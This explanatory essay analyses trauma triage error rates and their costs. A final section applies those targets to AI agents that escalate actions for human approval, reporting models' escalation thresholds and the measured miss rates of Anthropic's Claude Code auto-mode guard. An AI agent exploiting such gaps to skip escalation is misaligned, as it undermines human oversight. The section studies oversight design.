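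Both rates fall because of how the tool defines an error. It counts one only when two tests agree, so it can never find more errors than the matrix does in the same patients. These centers would go from failing both of the College's old targets to meeting both without any change in triage. Those targets, 5 and 35 percent, were set before the tool existed, so meeting them this way is weak evidence that triage is good enough.

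The associations with outcomes are better evidence, but they partly follow from how the indicator is defined. A long stay in intensive care is one of its items, so patients who meet the indicator will tend to have long hospital stays. The tool also removes about four in five of the cases the matrix flags as undertriage, and none of the three outcomes shows whether a reviewer would have found an error in those cases. To show that the tool is safe, researchers would also need to know how many of them were real misses.

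The matrix and the combined tool both fail to flag one group of patients. The bleeding patient with an ISS of 9 doesn't count as undertriaged under the tool, even without a full activation, because the ISS is too low. The Washington State Department of Health takes the safer approach of advising hospitals to review anyone who meets an item on the indicator but had no activation.

Other studies have found similar reductions. In children, *Combining Cribari matrix and Need For Trauma Intervention (NFTI)* (2020) found undertriage of 2.7 percent with both tests and 8.2 percent with the matrix alone. The undertriaged children had higher mortality, longer stays in intensive care and higher costs. This suggests that the combined test selects seriously ill children, but its criteria nearly guarantee that, because they require both severe injuries and either intensive treatment or death.

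Thede, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Cribari, does it apply in real time*, studied 552 highest-level activations at a community trauma center. Overtriage was 73 percent with the matrix and 56 percent when they added the indicator. They point out that the matrix can show how well a set of criteria works overall, but not which criteria the hospital should review. Someone has to look at the cases to identify those.

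### From a flagged case to a verdict

Case review starts after coders enter the patient's injuries in the trauma registry and the software lists possible errors. The American College of Surgeons requires hospitals to complete at least 80 percent of registry records within 60 days of discharge, so a review based on the ISS may come two months after the mistake.

A reviewer then reads the chart to find out what the crew reported, whether any of it met an activation criterion, which team came, and what the patient turned out to need. The College's standards require each hospital to write down who reviews which cases, and when a reviewer may close a case or must pass it to the next level. A case can end with a finding that staff did not follow the criteria, that the criteria they followed were inadequate, or that the patient never needed the full team.

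Dunham and colleagues show how reviewers reach these judgments. They sorted the 1,031 Ohio consultation patients by whether they had bleeding inside the skull, whether they were fully alert (a Glasgow Coma Scale score of 15), and whether their ISS was at least 16.

| Group | Patients | Undertriaged | Reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding in the skull, not fully alert | 77 | 77 | The score itself broke the hospital's triage protocol |
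| No bleeding in the skull, ISS of 16 or more | 60 | 14 | Paralyzed limbs, emergency removal of the spleen, or broken ribs with fast breathing |
| Bleeding in the skull, fully alert, ISS of 16 or more, from the scene | 43 | 0 | Staff could not have known about the bleeding |
| The same, but transferred from another hospital | 69 | 22 | The first hospital would have known that the bleeding was pressing on the brain |
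| All others, with an ISS below 16 | 782 | 0 | No major injury |

The reviewers counted 113 misses, or 11 percent. They confirmed 82 of the 218 misses that the ISS alone would give and added 31 patients with lower scores. Of the 46 patients without bleeding in the skull whom they cleared, 39 had broken ribs but normal breath sounds, vital signs and neurological function. The ISS is a poor guide to need in such patients. The method also saves work, because only 129 patients, about one in eight, needed a chart audit.

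The two groups of fully alert patients with bleeding in the skull show how much a verdict depends on what staff could have known. Twelve of the 43 patients from the scene needed intensive care because the bleeding was pressing on the brain, as did the 22 transferred patients. The reviewers counted only the transferred patients as undertriaged. That is fair to the staff, who can't act on a scan nobody has done. But if the hospital files those 12 cases as correct triage, it will never ask whether a different criterion, such as age or blood-thinning drugs, could have caught some of them.

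After reviewers decide whether a patient needed the trauma team, someone has to tell the people who made the original decision, including the ambulance service. Without waiting for the registry, Fresno's trauma division gave emergency department staff immediate feedback when they chose the wrong activation level.

### Broken rules and inadequate rules

Staff can miss a severely injured patient because they didn't follow the activation criteria (a compliance error) or because the patient met none of them (a criteria error). Training or better software can reduce compliance errors, but reducing criteria errors requires new criteria.

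Washington State's manual rate, described in the previous section, is the share of patients who met the criteria but got no activation. An outcome-based rate is based instead on the patients who turned out to need the team. The table shows which patients without an activation count as misses under each rate.

| | Met the criteria | Did not meet the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Needed the team | Both rates | Outcome-based rate only |
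| Did not need the team | Manual rate only | Neither |

In Fresno, about 1 percent of the 7,031 patients, or roughly 70, had a lower activation than the criteria required. The matrix classified 1,256 patients as undertriaged, so even if all 70 were among them, staff had followed the criteria in about 94 percent of those cases. Perfect compliance would have barely lowered the undertriage rate, and the hospital could lower it much only by broadening its criteria or changing the standard for undertriage.

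Davis and colleagues would go further and judge triage decisions by the activation criteria, since staff have those in front of them and can't know the ISS. That is a reasonable way to judge staff, but it doesn't test the criteria themselves, because a hospital whose criteria flagged nobody could report perfect compliance. Hospitals need to measure both compliance with the activation protocols and the protocols' accuracy, and the College's required audit filters include both.

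Harrigan and colleagues measured both when a Level I center in Virginia tried to improve compliance. At first, 56 emergency physicians chose the activation level and a dispatcher typed the reason into a text box. From May 2021, ten hospital dispatchers chose the level from a menu of criteria. The study compared the last seven and a half months of 2020 with the same period in 2021 and used the combined tool to measure errors.

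| | Before | After | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, for patients who met a vital-sign criterion | 70.3% | 79.3% | 0.023 |
| Undertriage | 6.0% | 3.2% | 0.002 |
| Overtriage | 46.6% | 57.4% | <0.001 |
| All patients correctly triaged | 78.4% | 74.6% | 0.007 |

Harrigan and colleagues conclude that the criteria need improvement, because overall accuracy fell even though staff followed them more closely. One likely cause of the drop is the criterion of a heart rate of 60 or less, which many healthy people meet. Physicians had applied it to only 45 percent of eligible patients, whereas the dispatchers applied it to 79 percent, and it was the only criterion for which compliance improved significantly.

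However, overall accuracy treats a miss and a needless activation as equally bad, an assumption trauma systems reject. The published rates imply about 18 fewer undertriaged and 57 more overtriaged patients per 1,000. That is about three needless activations for each miss avoided, so the change was worthwhile if a miss is at least four times as bad as a needless activation. The average ISS also fell from 10.4 to 8.7 between the two periods, so some of the change in both rates may have occurred because the later patients were less severely injured.

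Deaths did not change significantly in Virginia, but a study by Tignanelli et al., which Harrigan and colleagues cite, linked better compliance with the College's minimum criteria to lower mortality. It found the same tradeoff of less undertriage and more overtriage.

### Staff for the registry and the reviews

The American College of Surgeons requires at least half a full-time registry post for every 200 to 300 patients entered each year. Fresno's 7,031 patients average about 2,340 a year, which would require four to six full-time registrars. Every center must have at least one registrar certified in the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The College warns that producing reports and helping researchers take time away from coding, and that automated data entry may need extra oversight.

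Separate staff handle performance improvement, including case reviews. A center needs at least a half-time position for this above 500 entries a year and a full-time one above 1,000. In Fresno, the matrix flagged 2,104 possible errors in three years, or about 13 a week. If the combined tool reduced them by the same proportions as in the 38-center study, about five a week would remain. The best practical argument for the tool is that a reviewer can read five charts a week properly.

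### How many patients it takes to detect a change

Hospitals also need enough patients to tell a real change in undertriage from chance. Trauma System News' *Beyond the Cribari Grid* (2015) describes a large Level II center that changed its triage system because of one elderly patient who had met the criteria but got no activation. Overtriage went up a lot, and undertriage went up too. David Kashmer, the surgeon who tells the story, blames case-by-case monitoring, which makes hospitals react to extremes. He recommends collecting a large enough sample before and after any change, using this formula:

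n = p(1 − p) × (2 / d)²

Here p is the current undertriage rate, d is the smallest change the hospital wants to detect, and 2 is roughly the number of standard errors for 95 percent confidence. With a rate of 5 percent and a change of two percentage points:

n = 0.05 × 0.95 × (2 / 0.02)² = 475

That is enough patients to estimate one rate to within about two percentage points, but not to compare two periods, because chance affects both rates and the formula doesn't include the probability of detecting a real change. If undertriage rose from 5 to 7 percent, a hospital with 475 patients in each period would get a statistically significant result only about a quarter of the time.

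The usual formula for comparing two rates, with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, is:

n per period = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

For a rise from 5 to 7 percent, it gives:

7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0651) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,200

The hospital needs about 2,200 patients from before the change and another 2,200 from after it, all counted in the rate's denominator. For the matrix rate, the denominator is patients without a full activation, and Fresno would take about 15 months to collect each group. If the denominator is the severely injured, Fresno would need almost three years per group, and a Level I center with the minimum of 240 severely injured patients a year would need about nine years per group.

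A doubling from 5 to 10 percent is easier to detect, requiring about 430 patients in each period. For smaller changes, most hospitals would have to pool their data with others or rely on case reviews without rewriting their criteria after a single bad case.

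## What trauma systems achieve and what overtriage costs

Tillmann and colleagues studied triage in Ontario, Canada, from April 2009 to March 2020, using records of 281,268 injured people aged 16 or over. Of the 37,174 with severe injuries, 63.5 percent went first to a hospital that was not a trauma center. Overtriage was 12.3 percent as a share of patients with minor injuries and 52.9 percent as a share of everyone who arrived at a trauma center.

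Ambulance crews did not cause all of these misses. The records don't include how patients traveled, so the undertriage rate also counts people who walked in or came by car. About 10 percent of Ontarians lack ready access to a trauma center, though more than 80 percent live within an hour of one. The patients were also hard to triage, since half were 65 or older and 68 percent were injured in falls.

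The study's definitions made the crews' triage look more accurate. It excluded patients sent home from the emergency department of a hospital without a trauma center, even if their calculated ISS was high. It also counted some trauma center patients with a low ISS as correctly triaged, for example because they had needed a ventilator or a blood transfusion. The published counts imply 11,799 such patients. If they were counted as overtriaged, overtriage would be 16.5 percent of patients without severe injuries and 74.8 percent of trauma center arrivals.

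### New criteria in Ontario

In June 2014, Ontario announced new triage criteria that followed the 2011 American guideline, and it required every ambulance service to use them by June 2015. The new criteria counted any systolic blood pressure below 90, whereas the old ones counted only a pressure below 80 together with another warning sign. The province also dropped some weak mechanism-of-injury criteria, such as a car hitting a tree or a moose.

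Tillmann and colleagues measured the effect with an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before a change with the level and trend after it. In its simplest form, with one change, the model is:

log(rate) = a + b × (years since the start) + c × (0 before the change, 1 after) + d × (years since the change)

Here b is the old trend, c is the sudden jump and d is the change in the trend. The Ontario model had two change points, the announcement and the full rollout, and adjusted for season and patients' ages, health and injuries.

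| | Undertriage | Overtriage, share of minor injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly trend before the announcement | +1.0% | +1.5% |
| Jump at the announcement | Not significant | −10.8% |
| Jump at full rollout | −15.2% | Not significant |
| Yearly trend after rollout | +2.4% | −3.8% |

These are relative changes. If the overall undertriage rate of 63.5 percent dropped by 15.2 percent, it would fall to about 54 percent. It would then rise by 2.4 percent, or a little over one percentage point, each year. At that pace, the gain would disappear in about seven years. The study ended after nearly five years, when undertriage was still about 5 percent below its level just before the rollout.

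Tillmann and colleagues suggest that crews went back to relying on their own impression of who was severely injured as time passed after their training, though they still knew that such patients belonged in a trauma center. The researchers think poor criteria are unlikely to have caused the later rise in undertriage, because the same criteria had just reduced it. They recommend continued feedback to crews.

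That is plausible, but the study can't confirm it, because the researchers had no access to the crews' records. They could not tell whether a missed patient had met a criterion that the crew ignored or had met none. Undertriage was also rising before the new criteria, and the change in its trend after the rollout was not statistically significant, so whatever was pushing it up before 2014 may have continued.

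After the rollout, undertriage rose while overtriage fell, and the adjusted share of all patients who went to a trauma center fell by 4.2 percent a year. This pattern would appear if ambulance crews became generally more reluctant to drive past local hospitals. That reluctance could come from fading training, crowded trauma centers or pressure to keep ambulances available.

Two other studies give the habit explanation some support. *Right patient to the right place*, a study of a six-year education program for ambulance crews in South Korea, reports that undertriage fell significantly from 2016 to 2021 as medical guidance to crews increased. The fall shows that undertriage doesn't inevitably rise over time, though the correlation doesn't prove that the guidance caused it.

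*Trauma undertriage at a University Hospital in North Norway* reports that 15 percent of patients with an ISS of 16 or more at a hospital in Tromsø had no trauma team in 2018 and 2023, down from 32 percent in 2006 and 28 percent in 2013. Of the patients still missed, 63 percent had met at least one national activation criterion, so staff would have caught them by applying the criteria. Retraining would therefore help much more in Tromsø than in Fresno, where staff already followed the criteria almost perfectly.

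### Undertriage in other trauma systems

In the 2021 guideline, Newgard and colleagues cite a systematic review that found 14 to 34 percent undertriage and 12 to 31 percent overtriage in field triage. Ontario's overtriage is at the bottom of that review's range, but its undertriage is nearly twice the review's highest figure. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme* (Kang, Jung and colleagues, 2022) cites another review, of 21 studies, that found undertriage from 1 to 71.9 percent.

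The range is that wide mostly because the studies counted different things. Kang and colleagues report 20 percent undertriage for the American criteria at a Korean trauma center, meaning that 20 percent of the patients the criteria didn't flag were severely injured. Of all the severely injured patients, the criteria missed 30 percent. Every patient in the study had already reached the trauma center, so the study tested the criteria but not the crews' choice of hospital.

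Studies of whole regions or countries that divide by the number of severely injured patients are easier to compare.

| Trauma system | Severely injured patients outside the designated trauma centers |
|---|---|
| Ontario | 63.5% |
| Norway | 53.3% |
| Sweden | 39.4% |
| Seven regions of the western United States | 37.9% |
| United States | 34.0% |

The Scandinavian figures come from Bakidou and colleagues, the western figure from *The Cost Of Overtriage* (Newgard, Staudenmayer and colleagues, 2013), and the national figure from *Undertriage of major trauma patients in the US emergency departments* (Xiang, Wheeler and colleagues, 2014). Both American studies classified patients by the hospital that gave them most of their care, so a patient who was transferred to a Level I or II center is not counted as undertriaged. Ontario's figure is based on the first hospital only, which explains part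 of its higher rate, but even the lowest rate in the table is almost seven times the 5 percent limit.

### What it would take to reach 5 percent

Xiang and colleagues estimated how many more patients American trauma centers would have to treat if nobody were undertriaged. They used national emergency department records from 2010, which represented 169,523 patients with an ISS of 16 or more and a known level of care. Level I and II centers treated 111,914 of these patients and did not treat the other 57,609. Moving all 57,609 to these centers would increase their major trauma patients by 51.5 percent. Moving only enough to reach 5 percent undertriage would increase them by about 44 percent.

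Most of the added capacity would be for patients just above the threshold. Only 13,517 of the undertriaged patients had an ISS of 20 or more, and treating them would require 12.1 percent more capacity. The other 77 percent scored between 16 and 19, a range that includes patients with a single grade 4 injury. Undertriage was much more common in older patients, at 54.3 percent for those aged 85 and older compared with 22.4 percent for those aged 18 to 54. Bleeding inside the skull was the most common diagnosis among the undertriaged.

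The simulation moves only severely injured patients, which assumes they can be identified without error. *Assessing the feasibility of the American College of Surgeons' benchmarks*, a Pennsylvania study by Mohan, Rosengart and colleagues (2011), gives a much higher estimate. It covered more than 93,000 patients first seen at hospitals without a trauma center, where doctors had to decide whom to transfer. Undertriage was 69 percent and overtriage was 53 percent. Reaching 5 percent undertriage would have required roughly five times the existing trauma center capacity.

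The 69 percent excludes every patient whom a crew took straight to a trauma center, so it is not a statewide rate. *Undertriage in trauma* (Horst, Jammula and colleagues, 2018) found 33.6 percent undertriage across all of Pennsylvania. The fivefold estimate is still the more realistic warning, because doctors who transfer patients more readily will also transfer more people with minor injuries, and the trauma centers have to examine all of them.

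Doctors could also get better at telling the two groups apart. *Optimal approach to improving trauma triage decisions*, a cost-effectiveness analysis, finds that making doctors more willing to transfer patients adds more overtriage than improving their judgment does. Better judgment would cost $62,799 per quality-adjusted life-year (one additional year of life in full health). It is harder to bring about, though, because it requires training that works, while a health department can order doctors to transfer more patients.

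*The trade-offs in field trauma triage* (Newgard, Hsia and colleagues, 2013) studied 89,261 injured patients whom 48 ambulance agencies took to 105 hospitals in six western regions from 2006 to 2008. Only 5,711 patients, or 6.4 percent, had an ISS of 16 or more. The study used decision trees, which split patients into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, to find combinations of 40 roadside measurements and criteria that would raise sensitivity to 95 percent. The table's counts of severely injured patients are calculated from the published percentages.

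| | Criteria in use | 95 percent target |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.5% | 95% |
| Specificity | 62.8% | 18.7% |
| Severely injured, flagged | 4,997 | 5,425 |
| Severely injured, missed | 714 | 286 |
| Not severely injured, flagged | 31,104 | 67,927 |
| All flagged patients | 36,101 | 73,352 |

The stricter target would catch about 428 more severely injured patients and flag 36,823 more who were not severely injured, or about 86 needless trips for each additional severely injured patient caught. The number of patients bound for trauma centers would double, from about 33 to 67 a day across the six regions. Crews would flag 82 percent of all injured patients, so triage would hardly be selective.

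The smaller change of counting a Glasgow Coma Scale score of 14 or less as abnormal, instead of 13 or less, would raise sensitivity to 90.4 percent without a major loss of specificity. The study therefore suggests a target of 90 percent sensitivity, or 10 percent undertriage.

Even 90 percent may be optimistic, because estimates of the criteria's starting sensitivity vary widely. Kang and colleagues cite a later, prospective study by Newgard's group that found only 66.2 percent. In *The Cost Of Overtriage*, which covers the same years and some of the same cities, crews flagged just 58.2 percent of seriously injured patients. If the true figure is that low, trauma systems are much further from either target.

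Following existing rules more closely can reduce undertriage with relatively little added overtriage, at least for trauma team activation. Tignanelli, Vander Kolk and colleagues (2018), in *Noncompliance with American College of Surgeons Committee on Trauma recommended criteria*, studied 51,792 patients at all 29 verified Level I and II centers in Michigan. They could check four of the six activation criteria that the College then required. Of the 6,080 patients who met at least one, only 66 percent got a full activation, and among those with low blood pressure only 51 percent did. Full compliance would have meant 728 fewer undertriaged patients and 1,311 more overtriaged ones over three years, or fewer than two additional overtriaged patients for each case of undertriage avoided.

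### Whether meeting the target saves lives

A 2018 study found no significant difference in mortality between trauma centers with matrix undertriage below 5 percent and those above it. The adjusted odds ratio for death was 1.06 (95 percent confidence interval 0.85 to 1.33), where 1 means equal odds. This suggests that the 5 percent limit does not separate safe hospitals from dangerous ones.

However, that interval is too wide to rule out a meaningful effect, and the true effect on a hospital's overall mortality would be small anyway. Suppose a center treats 1,000 patients and 40 of them die. Doubling its matrix undertriage from 4 to 8 percent would add at most 40 misses. Even if each miss raised the patient's risk of death by five percentage points, which is a large effect, only two more patients would die. The odds ratio would be about 1.05, which is almost exactly what the study found and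 can't be distinguished from no effect with an interval that wide.

The comparison is weaker still because the matrix rate depends on how many patients with minor injuries a hospital registers. Differences in registration may partly determine which centers fall below 5 percent, and those centers may miss as large a share of their severely injured patients as centers above it. The study is therefore good evidence against using 5 percent matrix undertriage as a test of hospital safety, but poor evidence that missing severely injured patients is harmless.

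Studies that compare individual patients more often find harm from undertriage. Besides the evidence described earlier, *Right patient to the right place* associates undertriage with higher hospital mortality and longer stays. Tignanelli and colleagues report that undertriaged patients in Michigan had 1.9 times the odds of dying.

The Michigan odds ratio is weaker evidence than it looks because it takes no account of how badly the patients were injured. Of the 6,300 undertriaged patients, 433 died (6.9 percent), compared with 1,701 of the other 45,492 (3.7 percent), and these raw counts give the same odds ratio of 1.9 without any adjustment. Every undertriaged patient had, by definition, an ISS above 15, while the comparison group included everyone with a lower score, so the undertriaged would have died more often even if a full team made no difference.

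The same problem affects the study's comparison of patients who met an activation criterion. Among them, 30 percent of the undertriaged died, compared with 21 percent of the rest. But the rest included many people with lower injury scores, such as gunshot victims whose wounds turned out to be less serious.

The 728 patients who had met one of the hospital's own criteria for a full team accounted for half of the deaths among undertriaged patients, although they made up only 12 percent of the undertriaged. Mortality among the other 5,572 was 4 percent. If a full team could have saved some of the 433 who died, those patients were most likely among the 728. Some of the 728 may have been beyond help, though. A doctor might reasonably not call a surgeon for a very old patient with a fatal brain injury, and such decisions would also raise mortality in this group.

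Comparing the Michigan hospitals with one another gives stronger evidence, because it avoids setting severely injured patients against mildly injured ones. Centers that followed the criteria more often than average had 0.8 times the odds of death, after adjustment for patients' age, sex, race, ISS, Glasgow Coma Scale score and blood transfusions (P = 0.02). Triage may not explain the whole difference, since a hospital that follows its activation rules may also be better run in other ways.

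Confounding can hide harm as well as exaggerate it. It may have hidden harm in Fresno, where the patients who did not get a full activation were more stable to begin with.

A study can also miss patients who never reach the hospital where it collects data. *Undertriage of Pediatric Major Trauma at a Spanish Pediatric Trauma Center* classified nearly one in four children with major trauma as undertriaged and could not show any effect on their recovery or length of stay. But it included only children who eventually reached the center, so it would have missed any who died at the first hospital or stayed there and did badly. For this reason, the researchers warn against comparing their rate with the 5 percent target.

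The evidence supports trying to reduce undertriage, especially where staff are not following criteria they already have, but it doesn't support any particular percentage. To test the 5 percent limit, researchers would need to measure the share of severely injured patients missed, compare patients with similar injuries and vital signs, and include those who never reached a trauma center.

### The money

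*The Cost Of Overtriage* gives the best-known estimate of what overtriage costs, up to $136.7 million a year in 2008 dollars. That figure covers only seven western regions, where the paper analyzed 301,214 injured patients whom 94 ambulance agencies took to 122 hospitals from 2006 to 2008.

The researchers added up the costs of ambulances, emergency care, hospital stays and transfers, and adjusted for differences between patients. Treatment at a Level I center cost $5,590 more per patient than treatment at a hospital without a trauma center. Among patients with minor injuries, the difference was $4,833.

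They then identified 248,342 patients whom crews had not flagged under the triage criteria. Of these, 85,155 still went to a major trauma center, for reasons such as patient request or proximity. That is about 28,400 patients a year. Dividing $136.7 million by that number gives about $4,800 per patient, close to the extra cost of treating a minor injury at a Level I center.

So the famous figure measures the cost of taking patients to trauma centers when the criteria did not require it, rather than what trauma systems pay to keep undertriage low. A system could in principle save that money without changing the criteria. The criteria's false alarms are a separate group. Crews flagged 52,872 patients, of whom 45,663 were not seriously injured. At $4,800 each, those 45,663 patients would add roughly $73 million a year if all of them went to a trauma center.

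Even the $136.7 million would be hard to save in full. A trauma center has to pay for surgeons and operating rooms around the clock whether or not a patient with a sprained wrist comes in. If much of the extra $4,833 is that patient's share of fixed costs, sending the patient elsewhere shifts those costs to other patients. The study acknowledges that it can't explain why trauma centers cost more, and it assumes that they could survive with less revenue and that other hospitals could take the additional patients.

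Stricter adherence to the criteria could also increase undertriage. The unflagged group included 5,173 seriously injured patients. At least 477 of them were treated at a major trauma center, some perhaps after a transfer. If every unflagged patient were sent to another hospital instead, the ones who came directly would have to rely on that hospital to recognize that they needed a major trauma center.

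The cost figures do help in judging the 95 percent sensitivity target. Catching each extra severely injured patient would take 86 needless trips at $4,833 each, or about $416,000. If those patients benefited as much as the ones in the national comparison, where there were 1.9 fewer hospital deaths per 100 patients, each hospital death avoided would cost about $22 million. If we instead use the larger difference in deaths within a year, 3.4 per 100, each death avoided would cost about $12 million.

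These figures are rough because they count average costs as savings, rest on the assumption that every flagged patient is newly sent to a Level I center, and leave out disability, which better care may also prevent. But they agree with a formal cost-effectiveness analysis in which Newgard, Yang and Nishijima concluded that a high-sensitivity approach in line with national trauma policy is not cost-effective. The best value in their analysis depended on high specificity and on crews following the triage rules when they chose a hospital.

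### Crowding

Besides costing money, a needless trip to a trauma center ties up an ambulance and hospital staff. The longer drive keeps the ambulance from its next call. When the trauma team assembles, staff leave other patients in the emergency department, who wait longer and may be harmed as a result.

The burden of overtriage depends on how many extra patients each center receives. In Ontario, nine trauma centers received 28,494 overtriaged patients over 11 years, or about 290 per center each year, which is fewer than one a day. A busy hospital can absorb that, even though more than half of its trauma arrivals count as overtriaged. The 95 percent target in the western United States would be harder to absorb, because it would bring in about 34 more patients a day across six regions who don't need a trauma center, and they would not arrive at evenly spaced times.

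A high overtriage rate is therefore weak evidence of crowding on its own. A hospital also needs to know how many extra patients arrive at its busiest times, how long each one occupies a team and who has to wait meanwhile.

### When casualties exceed capacity

In a mass casualty event, survival can depend on the order in which staff see patients. Suppose three teams are available, each patient takes a team 20 minutes, and everyone arrives at once and is seen in random order. If crews send 12 critically injured people and six with minor injuries, overtriage is 33 percent of arrivals and a critical patient waits 50 minutes on average. With 48 minor injuries instead of six, overtriage is 80 percent and the average wait is more than three hours. If those 48 people arrived over a month instead, they would delay hardly anyone.

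Eric Frykberg, an American trauma surgeon, looked for this effect in terrorist bombings and found that critically injured survivors died at higher rates after bombings with more overtriage. His analysis is the main empirical basis for the view that overtriage can kill in a disaster. Such an effect is also likely because extra patients lengthen the wait for treatment.

Still, a correlation across bombings is weaker evidence than a comparison of patients. Few bombings have usable records, and those that do differ in explosion size, type of building, distance to hospitals and quality of local care. A chaotic response could increase both overtriage and deaths, even if the overtriaged patients delayed nobody's care.

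The two rates can also rise together because of how investigators define critical injury. In a hypothetical bombing, 100 people receive urgent care and five of them die. If investigators classify 50 of the 100 as critically injured, overtriage is 50 percent and mortality among the critically injured is 10 percent. If a stricter definition includes only 20 people, including all five who died, overtriage becomes 80 percent and critical mortality 25 percent, even though the patients and their care are the same. Unless investigators defined critical injury the same way for every bombing, some of the correlation could be an artifact.

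The 2021 guideline's exclusion of mass casualty events makes sense regardless of how strong Frykberg's correlation is. On an ordinary day, an unsure crew can take a patient to a trauma center with little risk to anyone else, but after a bombing the same choice could endanger others.

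## Setting unequal error targets for AI agents that escalate to people

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files, sending messages or using other tools. Most of its actions are harmless, but a few could delete a company's data or disclose the company's secrets. Many systems therefore escalate some actions, so that the agent must wait for a person's approval before taking them. As in field triage, two kinds of error are possible. A missed escalation is an action that should have gone to a person but did not, and a needless escalation is one that went to a person but did not need to.

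| Trauma care | AI agents |
|---|---|
| Injured patient | Proposed action |
| Triage criteria | A guard (a separate program that checks each action) or the agent's own judgment |
| Trauma team | Human reviewer |
| Severe injury | An action that a careful, fully informed reviewer would stop or change |
| Undertriage | Missed escalation |
| Overtriage | Needless escalation |

Applying trauma targets to agents in this way is a new idea, not an established method. The closest use of "overtriage" and "undertriage" in recent AI research seems to be in *From Days to Minutes* (2026), which reports 22.5 percent overtriage and 8.1 percent undertriage for an AI agent, both as shares of 467 health readings from remotely monitored patients. However, that agent judges the urgency of patients' readings and does not refer its own actions to anyone.

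### When an unsure agent should ask

The American College of Surgeons set its limits without estimating what either error costs. For agents, there is already a model that starts from the costs. DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, consider an agent that makes a prediction, estimates the probability p that it is right, and then either acts on it or asks a person. Let R be the cost of acting on a wrong prediction divided by the cost of a review. Acting then costs (1 − p) × R reviews on average, and asking costs one, so the agent should act only if:

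p > 1 − 1/R

The agent should act only when it is more than 75 percent sure if an error is four times as bad as a review, and more than 99 percent sure if an error is 100 times as bad. This rule is the same as the cost threshold for triage criteria, except that it counts the burden of every review, not just the needless ones. A miss four times as bad as a false alarm in the trauma formula therefore corresponds to an R of 5.

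DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, whether a hotel guest canceled and whether readers found a Wikipedia comment toxic. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple rule for similar cases, so the researchers could measure how often each model escalated at each accuracy level. They defined a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it escalates half the time. The last column of the table is calculated from the formula.

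| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio R for which it is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

The prompts that produced these thresholds did not include a cost ratio, so most of the thresholds are not mistakes in themselves. But a company whose errors cost four times as much as a review needs a threshold of 75 percent, and the closest model is six points away. Replacing GPT-5-nano with the larger GPT-5-mini would lower the threshold by 38 points with the same instructions.

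The right threshold doesn't help much if the agent misjudges its own accuracy. The models overestimated theirs in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66 percent). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80 percent and an actual accuracy of 78 percent, because its errors canceled out. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on toxic comments.

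The researchers then told two of the models that an error costs four times as much as a review. This worked best when the models also reasoned at length before choosing. With both changes, the share of correct choices between acting and escalating rose from 62 to 79 percent for Qwen3.5-9B and from 65 to 87 percent for GPT-5-mini. Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost calculation raised its share to nearly 100 percent, even for a type of decision not in the training data.

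That last result is less impressive than it sounds because the prompt supplied the accuracy figure, so the model only had to do the arithmetic. Without the figure, the trained model made up an optimistic one, and at a cost ratio of 4 it chose correctly only 48 to 68 percent of the time. An agent about to delete a folder usually has no such figure. Newer models have replaced several of those tested, so the exact thresholds matter less than the differences between them. A company has to measure the threshold of the agent it uses, and do so again whenever it changes the model.

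### Why the trauma percentages do not transfer

Suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 actions a day, and 100 of them, or 1 percent, need a person. That rate is a plausible order of magnitude. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that 0.8 percent of 998,481 actions by agents using Anthropic's Claude models appeared to be irreversible, although not every irreversible action needs a person.

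To catch 95 of the 100 while keeping needless escalations to 35 percent of all escalations, the guard can escalate about 146 actions, of which 51 are needless. Those 51 are about 0.5 percent of the 9,900 harmless actions. If ten actions a day need a person, the guard can flag only about 0.05 percent of the harmless ones. The hospital in the earlier example, where 10 percent of patients are severely injured, could meet the same two targets with a false-alarm rate of 5.7 percent.

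The table shows what happens with a guard that catches 95 percent of the actions that need a person.

| Actions needing a person, of 10,000 | False-alarm rate | Escalations | Needless share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 146 | 35% |
| 100 | 5% | 590 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 15 | 35% |
| 10 | 5% | 509 | 98% |

A false-alarm rate of 5 percent would be good enough for the hospital, but here it produces 590 escalations a day, 495 of them needless. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly notes that even a low false-positive rate can overwhelm reviewers of software-writing agents when most actions are harmless.

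The other definitions of the trauma rates work no better. A 35 percent limit on the share of harmless actions escalated would allow 3,465 needless escalations a day. Under the matrix definition of undertriage, a guard that never escalated anything would meet the limit.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a real guard with this problem. The guard checks the actions of Claude Code, a coding agent, in two stages. A quick filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check then reconsiders the actions the filter flagged. The last two columns apply Anthropic's measured rates to the invented 10,000 actions, of which 100 need a person.

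| | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed | Actions flagged | Needless share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 935 | 90% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 123 | 32% |

The second stage would avoid about 800 needless flags a day but let about ten more dangerous actions through, or roughly 77 needless flags avoided for each additional miss. Trauma systems make the opposite choice. Anthropic's choice is reasonable if a miss is less than 77 times as bad as a needless flag. That may be true when the miss deletes a branch of code, but hardly when it deletes a customer database. Anthropic says the guard shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

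The 17 percent is also uncertain because it is based on only 52 dangerous actions (the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 9 to 30 percent). The rate depends heavily on the kind of action. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the guard missed 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81 percent) when researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich tested it on tasks that included vague instructions.

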